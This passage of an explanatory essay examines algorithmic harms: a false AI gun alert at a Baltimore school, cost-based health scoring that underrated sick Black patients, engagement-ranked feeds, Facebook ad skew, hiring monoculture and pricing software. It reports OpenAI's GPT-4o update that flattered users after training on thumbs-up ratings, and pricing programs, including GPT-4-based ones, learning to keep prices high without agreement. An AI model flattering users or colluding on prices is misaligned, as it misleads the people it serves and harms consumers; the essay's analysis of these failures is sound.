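- **7:17 p.m.** Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct.
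- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police pointed guns at the four teenagers, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon.

Only the district's central safety staff were supposed to call the police about an alert. The principal got a copy for information. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that she had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal said that she noticed it only after speaking to police who had already cleared the grounds. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' suit claims that she overrode the cancellation, and that the officers had the picture of Allen with his crisps but did not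 look at it properly before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

If the inspector general is right, automation bias played at most a small part in the incident. Three people looked at the picture and correctly rejected the alert within about two minutes. But the original alert remained on a dozen other phones, so one person who had missed the cancellation could still act on it. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

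The company's own check did fail, and a similar one apparently failed at a Florida school that went into lockdown over a clarinet. Jacobs explains in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that analysts at ZeroEyes, which supplies the school's system, are supposed to confirm each alert before it goes out. The analysts could have approved this one without trusting the software too much. Most people in that job would do the same, because approving a false alarm usually causes little trouble, while an analyst who rejects a picture of a real gun might have to live with a massacre.

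### When an error rate becomes an accepted cost

After the incident at Kenwood, Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed", and the schools superintendent said it "did what it was supposed to do" (CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). In a sense they were right. Omnilert says it built the system to send anything that could be a firearm to a person for review, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. A system built this way will regularly flag things that aren't guns. It can still miss real guns, as the same product did before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

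Fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawsuit counts all the others as false positives. That may overstate the error rate a little, since some alerts might be correct but need no call, such as one for a gun on a police officer's belt. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in the county. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, which works out to about one false alarm per camera every two years. That rate is impressively low, but almost every alert is still a false alarm because pupils with guns are much rarer than false alarms.

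Nobody at the district intended the system to flag Allen, but anyone there could have predicted that it would flag somebody harmless that day, though not who it would be. A single error can therefore be an accident even when the deployer has chosen to accept the error rate. A deployer makes that choice when it knows roughly what the rate is, could reduce it or make its consequences milder, and carries on anyway.

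Knowingly accepting some harm isn't always wrong. Hospitals screen for cancer even though they know it will frighten some healthy patients, but those patients can usually decline the test, and they are the ones who stand to benefit from it. A benefits agency that accepts false accusations saves money, while the people it accuses suffer for its mistakes.

Whether a harm counts as an accident also depends on which risks the deployer accepted. Baltimore County accepted frequent false alerts on the understanding that trained staff would cancel them, which takes little effort and harms nobody. It did not accept armed police surrounding teenagers because a snack was mistaken for a gun, and its procedure was meant to prevent that. So what happened to Allen was an accident. But if one false alert in 5,000 slipped past the safeguards, then at 12 a day, armed police would respond to a harmless pupil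 about every 14 months. The district retrained its administrators and police partners, and in November 2026 it was still using Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). If the same thing happens again, it will be much harder to call it an accident.

The Home Office had less excuse, because its officials knew from 2016 that some of the people they were telling to leave might have done nothing wrong. Even its own expert's estimate of under 1%, the most favourable available, meant that as many as 350 people could be innocent. The National Audit Office found no evidence that officials had actively looked for these innocent people.

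Before 2016 the Home Office had no estimate, which exposes a weakness in the test. If a deployer accepts only the harm it knows about, it can avoid responsibility by never measuring its errors. The test must also count what the deployer could easily have found out. Michigan's agency could have checked a random sample of 20 of the computer's own fraud decisions by hand. At an error rate of 93%, about 19 would have been wrong.

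## Systems that meet their target and still do harm

Michigan's agency could have found its errors by checking a sample of cases, because the computer's findings were wrong by the agency's own standard. Some harmful systems would pass such a check because they are very good at predicting or maximising a quantity, but it isn't the quantity their developers cared about. The victims are often people the system overlooks rather than people it wrongly flags.

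### How a good proxy can pick the wrong people

Suppose a clinic has a nurse who can give extra help to two of its five patients. The clinic wants to help the sickest, judged by their number of chronic conditions. But its billing records are easier to use, so it ranks patients by what their care cost last year.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost of care last year |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | $14,000 |
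| Bill | 3 | $11,000 |
| Carla | 6 | $8,000 |
| Dev | 5 | $7,000 |
| Ed | 1 | $2,000 |

The clinic chooses Ann and Bill, who have five conditions between them, and passes over Carla and Dev, who have eleven. Perhaps Carla's care costs little because she can't get time off work to see a doctor. Every figure in the table is correct. If next year's costs follow the same pattern, a model that predicts them perfectly will select the same two patients.

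Cost has some value as a proxy here. If the nurse had time for four patients, ranking by cost would pick the same four as ranking by illness. With three places, ranking by cost reaches patients with 11 conditions in total instead of 14, a loss of one condition per place. The loss rises to three per place with two places, and to four with only one. It rises because, with fewer places, the clinic's choice depends more on the top of the list, where cost and illness disagree most.

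To put this generally, let *V* be what the designers value and *P* the proxy. The two part wherever one candidate is higher than another on *P* but lower on *V*. A system that selects on *P* then takes the wrong one. If *V* and *P* follow a joint bell curve with correlation *ρ*, the average loss compared with selecting on *V* itself is:

$$\text{loss per place} = (1-\rho)\, i\, \sigma_V$$

Here *σ*<sub>V</sub> is the standard deviation of *V*, a measure of how much it varies between candidates, and *i* is how many standard deviations above average the selected candidates are on *P*. These candidates are *ρi* standard deviations above average on *V*, while candidates selected on *V* itself would be *i* above. With a correlation of 0.8, the loss per place is about 0.16 standard deviations of *V* when the system selects the top half of candidates, and about 0.45 when it selects the top 3%.

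The formula also supports the best general defence of proxies. With that correlation, the top 3% on *P* still average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on *V*, far better than a lottery would do. Designers who cannot measure *V* may have no better option.

Results can be worse than the formula suggests if people or programs can create new candidates that score well on *P*. A school can raise its test results by teaching better or by changing its pupils' wrong answers, which Sarah Wysocki suspected had happened in Washington. If cheating is easier than teaching better, more pressure to raise *P* can lower *V*. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law.

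### Health costs and health needs

The clinic is a simplified version of a real case. American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and use commercial software to decide who needs them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the product's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

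The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to score every patient. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and it did not use race.

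Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients, so checking it against its own target would have revealed little wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs had to understate how ill Black patients were.

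Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport, childcare or time off work. Some Black patients distrust doctors or receive different treatment from them. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a White doctor. The lower costs came from less surgery and fewer specialist visits. Black patients cost more in emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some got treatment late.

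#### What a different label changes

The study's best-known result is that removing the gap in health would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used patients' health during the year the score was supposed to predict, so no hospital could have done this in advance. The simulation also replaced White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White patients who had missed the threshold.

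A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and compared the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
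| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected, but made it worse at identifying expensive patients.

Doctors did not correct much of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

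#### Was cost a reasonable choice?

Obermeyer and colleagues say that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. The programme exists partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most might benefit the most from it. Insurers already have good records of costs, but nobody has a single precise measure of health. The choice was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

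*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of whether cost was a valid measure would also have cleared the model, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. The paper objects that cost is not an ethically adequate stand-in for need when some groups have worse access to care. It calls for ethical review to begin before anyone trains a model, because training builds in the choice of label.

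Even so, avoidable costs would have been easier to defend as a label than total costs. These programmes do not reduce overall spending, and they increase some costs, such as home help, but they work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. A developer who only wanted to save money would therefore have had some reason to predict avoidable costs, and that label would also have selected more Black patients.

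The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Researchers now treat the case as a standard example of *label bias*, a systematic difference between the label and the outcome that matters (see, for example, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*). Testing for label bias need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a detection method could identify the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. But a developer has to think of a better label before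 any method can identify it.

### Feeds that keep people reading

Social media companies find it hard to measure what they want their feeds to achieve, so most use engagement instead. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. The feed met its target. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with one that showed the newest tweets first.

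*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

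Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and political tweets by 0.75. The feed's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and people felt worse about that side after reading them (0.17), though these two effects were fairly small.

Users rated tweets in the ranked feed very slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people said they wanted on most subjects but a poor one for politics, where someone may read every insult in an argument about immigration and still wish he hadn't seen it.

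One could argue that a user's behaviour is better evidence of what he wants than his answer to a survey. People say they want serious journalism and then read gossip, and it would be rather patronising for a company to discount the gossip. Engagement can also reflect a deliberate choice. Research found that many viewers of extreme YouTube videos arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had earlier accused YouTube of leading viewers to such videos step by step. Partly to account for such choices, Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The ranked feed contained more anger than those tweets, though someone might still want the angriest tweets from the accounts he follows.

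Users' stated preferences are also a flawed proxy. The researchers built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted more of. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It cut hostility towards the user's own side and left hostility towards opponents about the same. This feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per user, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so a company with millions to choose from might do better. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell a lot and the feed no longer leaned further towards the user's own side.

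Companies also have a practical reason to rely on engagement. Users rarely fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, whereas every visit produces data on what they read. A company that relied only on stated preferences would know very little about most of its users.

The evidence of lasting harm is much weaker. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, measured users' feelings about the other party between two weeks and three months after the experiments began. Changing how the platforms ranked posts had no significant effect on those feelings. That result is compatible with Twitter users feeling worse right after reading a tweet, since the feeling may not last.

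The null results do not settle the question either, because an experiment that changes only some users' feeds cannot detect an effect that reaches everyone. If ranking rewards anger, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrier posts, which people with a chronological feed would also see. Twitter's ranked feed showed people more political anger than they said they wanted, at least in a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, but it is unknown whether the feed left them more hostile a month later.

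### A chatbot that flattered its users

Developers can train a chatbot to write whatever earns the best ratings, whereas a feed can only choose from existing posts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

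OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

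A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Suppose a man asks whether to quit his job and put his savings into a friend's restaurant. He may give a thumbs-up to "What a brave decision!" and a thumbs-down to a question about the restaurant's accounts. He finds out which answer was better a year after rating them. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

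The new signal was probably one of several causes. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's own early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the new signal's effect.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, though none of those it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. It then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same measure it had just added to the training. A test that uses the same measure as the training cannot show where that measure goes wrong. If users tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both.

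Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company chose the numbers over their impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has not said how many people acted on bad advice in the meantime. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare effect could have reached many people.

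OpenAI defends its use of user feedback by saying that it builds its models for users and needs to know what they think. That seems right, and a company that ignored ratings would probably make a worse chatbot. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the figures look good. This relies on people noticing when *P* and *V* diverge, which is harder than reading a score but may be the only way to catch a problem that nobody knows how to measure yet.

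### Why fewer women saw a science advert

In advertising, the gap can arise even when the advertiser specifies the right audience. A small website about careers in science and technology ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) found that Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. In the raw totals for people aged 35 to 44, men saw it about 45% more often than women.

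Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% against 0.131%), so the program had probably not learned that women weren't interested. Women also used Facebook more than men did, so they weren't hard to find there. Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the program had picked up local prejudice about women's work, but the gap was no larger in countries where fewer women had jobs or schooling.

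The remaining explanation is price. Whenever a user loads a page, Facebook holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The winner depends on how much each will pay and how relevant Facebook expects the advert to be. Suppose the science website will pay up to 20 cents for any click. A shop selling household goods will pay 30 cents for a woman's click but only 15 for a man's, because women buy more from it. If the adverts are equally relevant, the website wins only the auction for the man, even though it wants to reach both and the shop isn't trying to keep its advert from women.

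Several facts support this account. Facebook recommended higher bids for reaching women than men, especially in the age groups where the gap in reach was widest. At one online retailer, women who clicked on adverts were more likely than men to buy something, so shops had a reason to pay more to reach them. Similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men than women. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not see the auctions, and recommended bids are only a rough guide to what competitors paid.

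The website could not easily correct the imbalance. When the researchers tried running separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the advert, because targeting a job advert at one sex breaks US federal law. Publishing the code would not have helped much either. It would have shown a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down, which sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know that advertisers pay more to reach women.

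#### Predictions about who will be interested

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought their own Facebook adverts to find out what else affects delivery. They confirmed that an advertiser's budget affects who sees an advert. When they ran identical adverts to the same audience, men made up over 55% of the people reached on a very low budget and under 45% on a high one.

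Content mattered more. An advert about bodybuilding could go to an audience that was over 80% male, and one about cosmetics to an audience over 90% female, although the researchers had targeted the same people and spent the same amount on each. To test whether this happened because men and women responded differently once they saw the adverts, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while a computer could still read the image. Facebook still sent the invisible "masculine" pictures to audiences that were about 60% male and the "feminine" ones to audiences about 45% male. Since nobody could see a difference, Facebook's software must have been predicting who would be interested.

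The same thing happened with job adverts that all had the same intended audience. In the most extreme case, adverts for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts and 75% Black for taxi firm adverts. These figures cover only the researchers' own adverts, so they don't show who sees the average job advert.

These results are consistent with those for the science advert, although women were keener to click on that one. Prices and predicted interest are separate influences that can reinforce or oppose each other.

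Predicting relevance can help both viewers and advertisers. Most people who don't lift weights would rather not see adverts for protein powder, and the advertiser would rather not pay to show them. Ali and colleagues accept that a skewed audience is not always wrong. But a woman who would happily work in a lumber yard loses a chance to hear about a job there when Facebook predicts that she wouldn't be interested. She can't complain about an advert she never saw, and the employer may not know that it didn't reach her. The two studies leave open whether this is unlawful *disparate impact*, a heavier burden on one protected group whatever anyone intended.

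Facebook could reduce the skew by showing job adverts to a random sample of the people an employer wants to reach, or by listing them on a separate page where anyone can search. Ignoring predicted interest alone would not be enough, because differences in price would remain. Each option would probably cost the platform or its advertisers money, or make the adverts less useful to some of the people who see them.

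### Accident or design decision?

People who call these harms accidents can point out that nobody intended them. The makers of the health algorithm did not want to overlook sick Black patients, and they helped correct the problem once they knew of it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's written guidance for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy.

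People who call these harms design decisions can point out that somebody chose the target. The health algorithm worked as specified, and another label would have produced a different list of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues say that choosing the label is perhaps the most important decision in developing such a model, but that the bias can arise inadvertently. In a lawsuit over its adverts, Facebook argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call this misleading, because Facebook's own predictions helped to decide who saw the adverts.

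Both sides describe something true. A driver who types the wrong address into a working satnav ends up in the wrong place without having decided to go there. Similarly, the developers of the health algorithm decided to predict cost, but they did not decide to give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. They were wrong about how closely cost tracked need.

If an accident means unintended behaviour by the system, only some of these cases clearly qualify. GPT-4o's flattery was an accident, because OpenAI had written down that it did not want its models to behave that way. However, OpenAI acknowledges that it chose to launch the update despite the testers' doubts. The health algorithm was not an accident in this sense, because it behaved as its developer intended and the intention was mistaken. The science advert was an accident from the website's point of view, but Facebook's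 auction worked as Facebook intended.

The label also depends on what the designers wanted. The proxy argument assumes that they care about *V* and have settled for *P*. This is plausible for a hospital but less obvious for a social network. The network might say that it wants people to enjoy their feed, but it earns its money by showing adverts to people who keep reading. If the company mainly values revenue, engagement is quite a good proxy, and an angry feed is not a mistake by its standards, even though it harms users.

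How an organisation responds when it learns of the gap gives some evidence about this. The health algorithm's manufacturer tested a new label, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Neither response proves good motives, since both had reputations to protect. But if a company knows its proxy is hurting people, has a workable alternative and still keeps the old target, it can no longer call the harm an unlucky side effect of a reasonable choice.

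## Harm that no single actor causes

A company that keeps a target it knows is hurting people has made a decision that others can criticise, but some harms involve no such decision. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young described one such harm in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death.

Young's invented example is Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move out because a developer is converting her building into condominiums. She looks for a flat near the suburban shopping centre where she works, but the rents are too high, so she spends her savings on a car so she can live further away. Subsidised housing has a two-year waiting list. She finally finds a small flat she can afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she no longer has the money. She and her children may become homeless.

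Nobody in the story has broken the law or treated Sandy badly. Young calls her position a *structural injustice*, meaning that ordinary social processes put large groups at risk of deprivation or domination while giving others more opportunities. The developer, the landlords and the housing office all pursue reasonable aims within accepted rules, but together their actions leave some people with nowhere to live.

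Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural harm suggests that we can recognise such cases by asking whether the risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved better. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly counts a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

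This counterfactual test makes more sense for the risk to a group than for what happens to one member of it. If the last landlord had waived the deposit, Sandy would have had a home, but another family would have missed out on that flat, so just as many people would be homeless.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each reject half of a large group of equally qualified applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same model, they reject the same half, so 50% of applicants are rejected everywhere, even though each employer's rejection rate is unchanged.

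*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For the ten employers, the ratio is 512.

Something like this reportedly happened to Kyle Behm, whose story Cathy O'Neil tells in her book. Employers repeatedly rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

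If one of the ten employers switched to an independent method, the share rejected everywhere would fall from 50% to 25%. That is still about 250 times the original figure, so most of the harm passes the counterfactual test. However, the company that sells the model could fix the problem alone. The harm is more clearly structural when employers buy different models from different companies and the models still make the same mistakes.

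#### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared three competing commercial systems for each of images, speech and text. Across eleven datasets, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies, so errors may not become more varied as models improve.

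Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the models' rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case a good recruiter would have rejected them too.

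In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tried to separate agreement about qualifications from shared prejudice. They gave ten models from different companies a vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which to call for interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, leaving everything else the same. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If the models had chosen independently at random, about 1% of candidates would have met this threshold.

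The researchers tested each model before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a program that predicts text into a useful assistant. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the rise seems to have come from models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which employers want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones.

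The gap between age groups is better evidence of unfairness than the overall rate, because one of the two candidates had to lose each comparison, and someone who keeps losing to a better-qualified rival has not obviously been treated unfairly. The study also used models small enough to run on a single chip, and short profiles instead of full CVs, so employers' own systems may behave differently.

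#### The number of jobs stays the same

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the calculation about the ten employers is misleading because it assumes that each employer hires everyone its model approves of. On that assumption, independent decisions leave almost nobody without an offer, but only because the employers have created many more jobs.

Suppose instead that there are 1,000 applicants and each of the ten employers has 50 vacancies. There are 500 jobs, so 500 people will be out of work whichever models the employers use. With a shared model, the first employer hires the top 50, the next hires the 50 below them, and so on. An applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because the higher-ranked applicants have taken jobs and are no longer competing.

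A shared model could still shut out everyone of a particular race or age. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate models could do this too, since an applicant can come second on every list and get no job. Which arrangement is riskier depends on how biased the models are. If every available model ranks some group last, a shared model will exclude one group, while a mixture of models might not. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to find and correct when it comes from a single ranking.

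Kim and colleagues' results partly support them. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying to 30 firms instead of one only roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when the firms shared a model, compared with about a sevenfold increase when the firms' preferences were random.

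The objection seems right about the total number of people without work, but it doesn't show that the choice of model is harmless. If employers use the same model year after year, the same people will tend to be out of work each time, whereas varied methods would spread unemployment across more people. Ten years of unemployment for one person is probably worse than one year each for ten people. Someone like Behm suffers even if his rejection gives somebody else a job.

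#### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also lead employers to hire worse people. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. In some cases, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

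An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two candidates are equally good and a third is bad. A firm's own ranking puts the bad candidate first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. The algorithm never puts the bad candidate first, and puts them second 34% of the time and last 66%, so it is better all round.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire always gets a good candidate. The second has to take the next name on the same list, which is the bad candidate 34% of the time. If both use their own rankings, the first firm hires the bad candidate 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the second firm hires the bad candidate 25% of the time. This is because it ranks the bad candidate first 10% of the time, and second behind the person just hired 15% of the time. Overall, one of the firms hires the bad candidate in 10% + 90% × 25%, or 32.5%, of cases.

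The table shows the chance that a firm hires the bad candidate, averaged over going first and going second.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 16.25% | 17.5% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 7.65% | 17% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up at 17% instead of 16.25%. The second firm loses the benefit of a second opinion, which here matters slightly more than the algorithm's greater accuracy.

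The loss in this example is small, and it may usually be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most such a market can lose and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms account for their rivals' behaviour instead of all pursuing the top-scoring candidates.

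The example also exposes a problem with the counterfactual test. If one of the firms went back to its own ranking, the chance that anyone hired the bad candidate would fall from 34% to about 25%. One actor could undo the harm, so by this test it isn't structural. But that firm's own risk would rise from 17% to 17.5%, while its competitor got the benefit. One could instead ask whether the harm would remain if someone else with the same incentives took that actor's place. By this *replacement test* the harm is structural, because any sensible manager would choose the algorithm.

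### Prices that rise without an agreement

The two tests also give different results for pricing software. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

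Each program kept a table. The rows were the possible combinations of prices in the previous round, and the columns were the prices it could charge next. With 15 prices available to each of two sellers, that made 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell held an estimate *Q* of the profit that would eventually follow from charging price *p* in situation *s*. After each round the program updated the cell it had just used:

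$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here *π* is the profit just earned, *s′* is the new situation, *α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. The programs mostly tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

A program like this can learn not to undercut its rival. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price. A seller who undercuts earns 15 once, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 4 in each of the next two rounds before prices recover. Undercutting therefore earns 23 over three rounds, compared with 30 for keeping the price high. The program can end up with a higher number in the cell for the high price without any concept of a rival or a cartel.

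In the experiment, profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This response is evidence against the possibility that the programs charged high prices only because they hadn't yet learned that undercutting was profitable.

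Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and a shop that changed its prices every hour would take 57 years to get through 500,000. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the result would then depend on how well the simulation matched the company's real competitors. The design of the program matters too. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

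Evidence from real markets is harder to get. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and react to rivals faster. In the 2020 version of their paper, margins in places with two stations did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, starting about a year after both had adopted it. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor.

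This pattern fits the theory that the programs had learned to compete less. If the software had just been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. But the researchers had to guess which stations were using it, and stations that buy such software may differ from those that don't. They tried to correct for this by using decisions at the brands' headquarters, which affect many stations and depend less on local conditions.

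Language models can produce similar results without long training. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had programs based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's. The instructions asked for high long-run profits and did not mention collusion. The programs soon charged more than competitive prices, and small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how much more. This sensitivity makes it hard to predict what a real shop's software would do, as do the study's older model and much simpler market than most shops face. An owner could also raise prices by adding an innocent-looking sentence to the instructions, without ever knowing that the sentence was the cause.

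In a German town with two petrol stations, either owner could prevent the price rise by not using the pricing software, so the harm fails the counterfactual test. It passes the replacement test, because most owners would buy a program that promised better margins. Each driver pays a few cents more per litre and cannot tell that anything has happened.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

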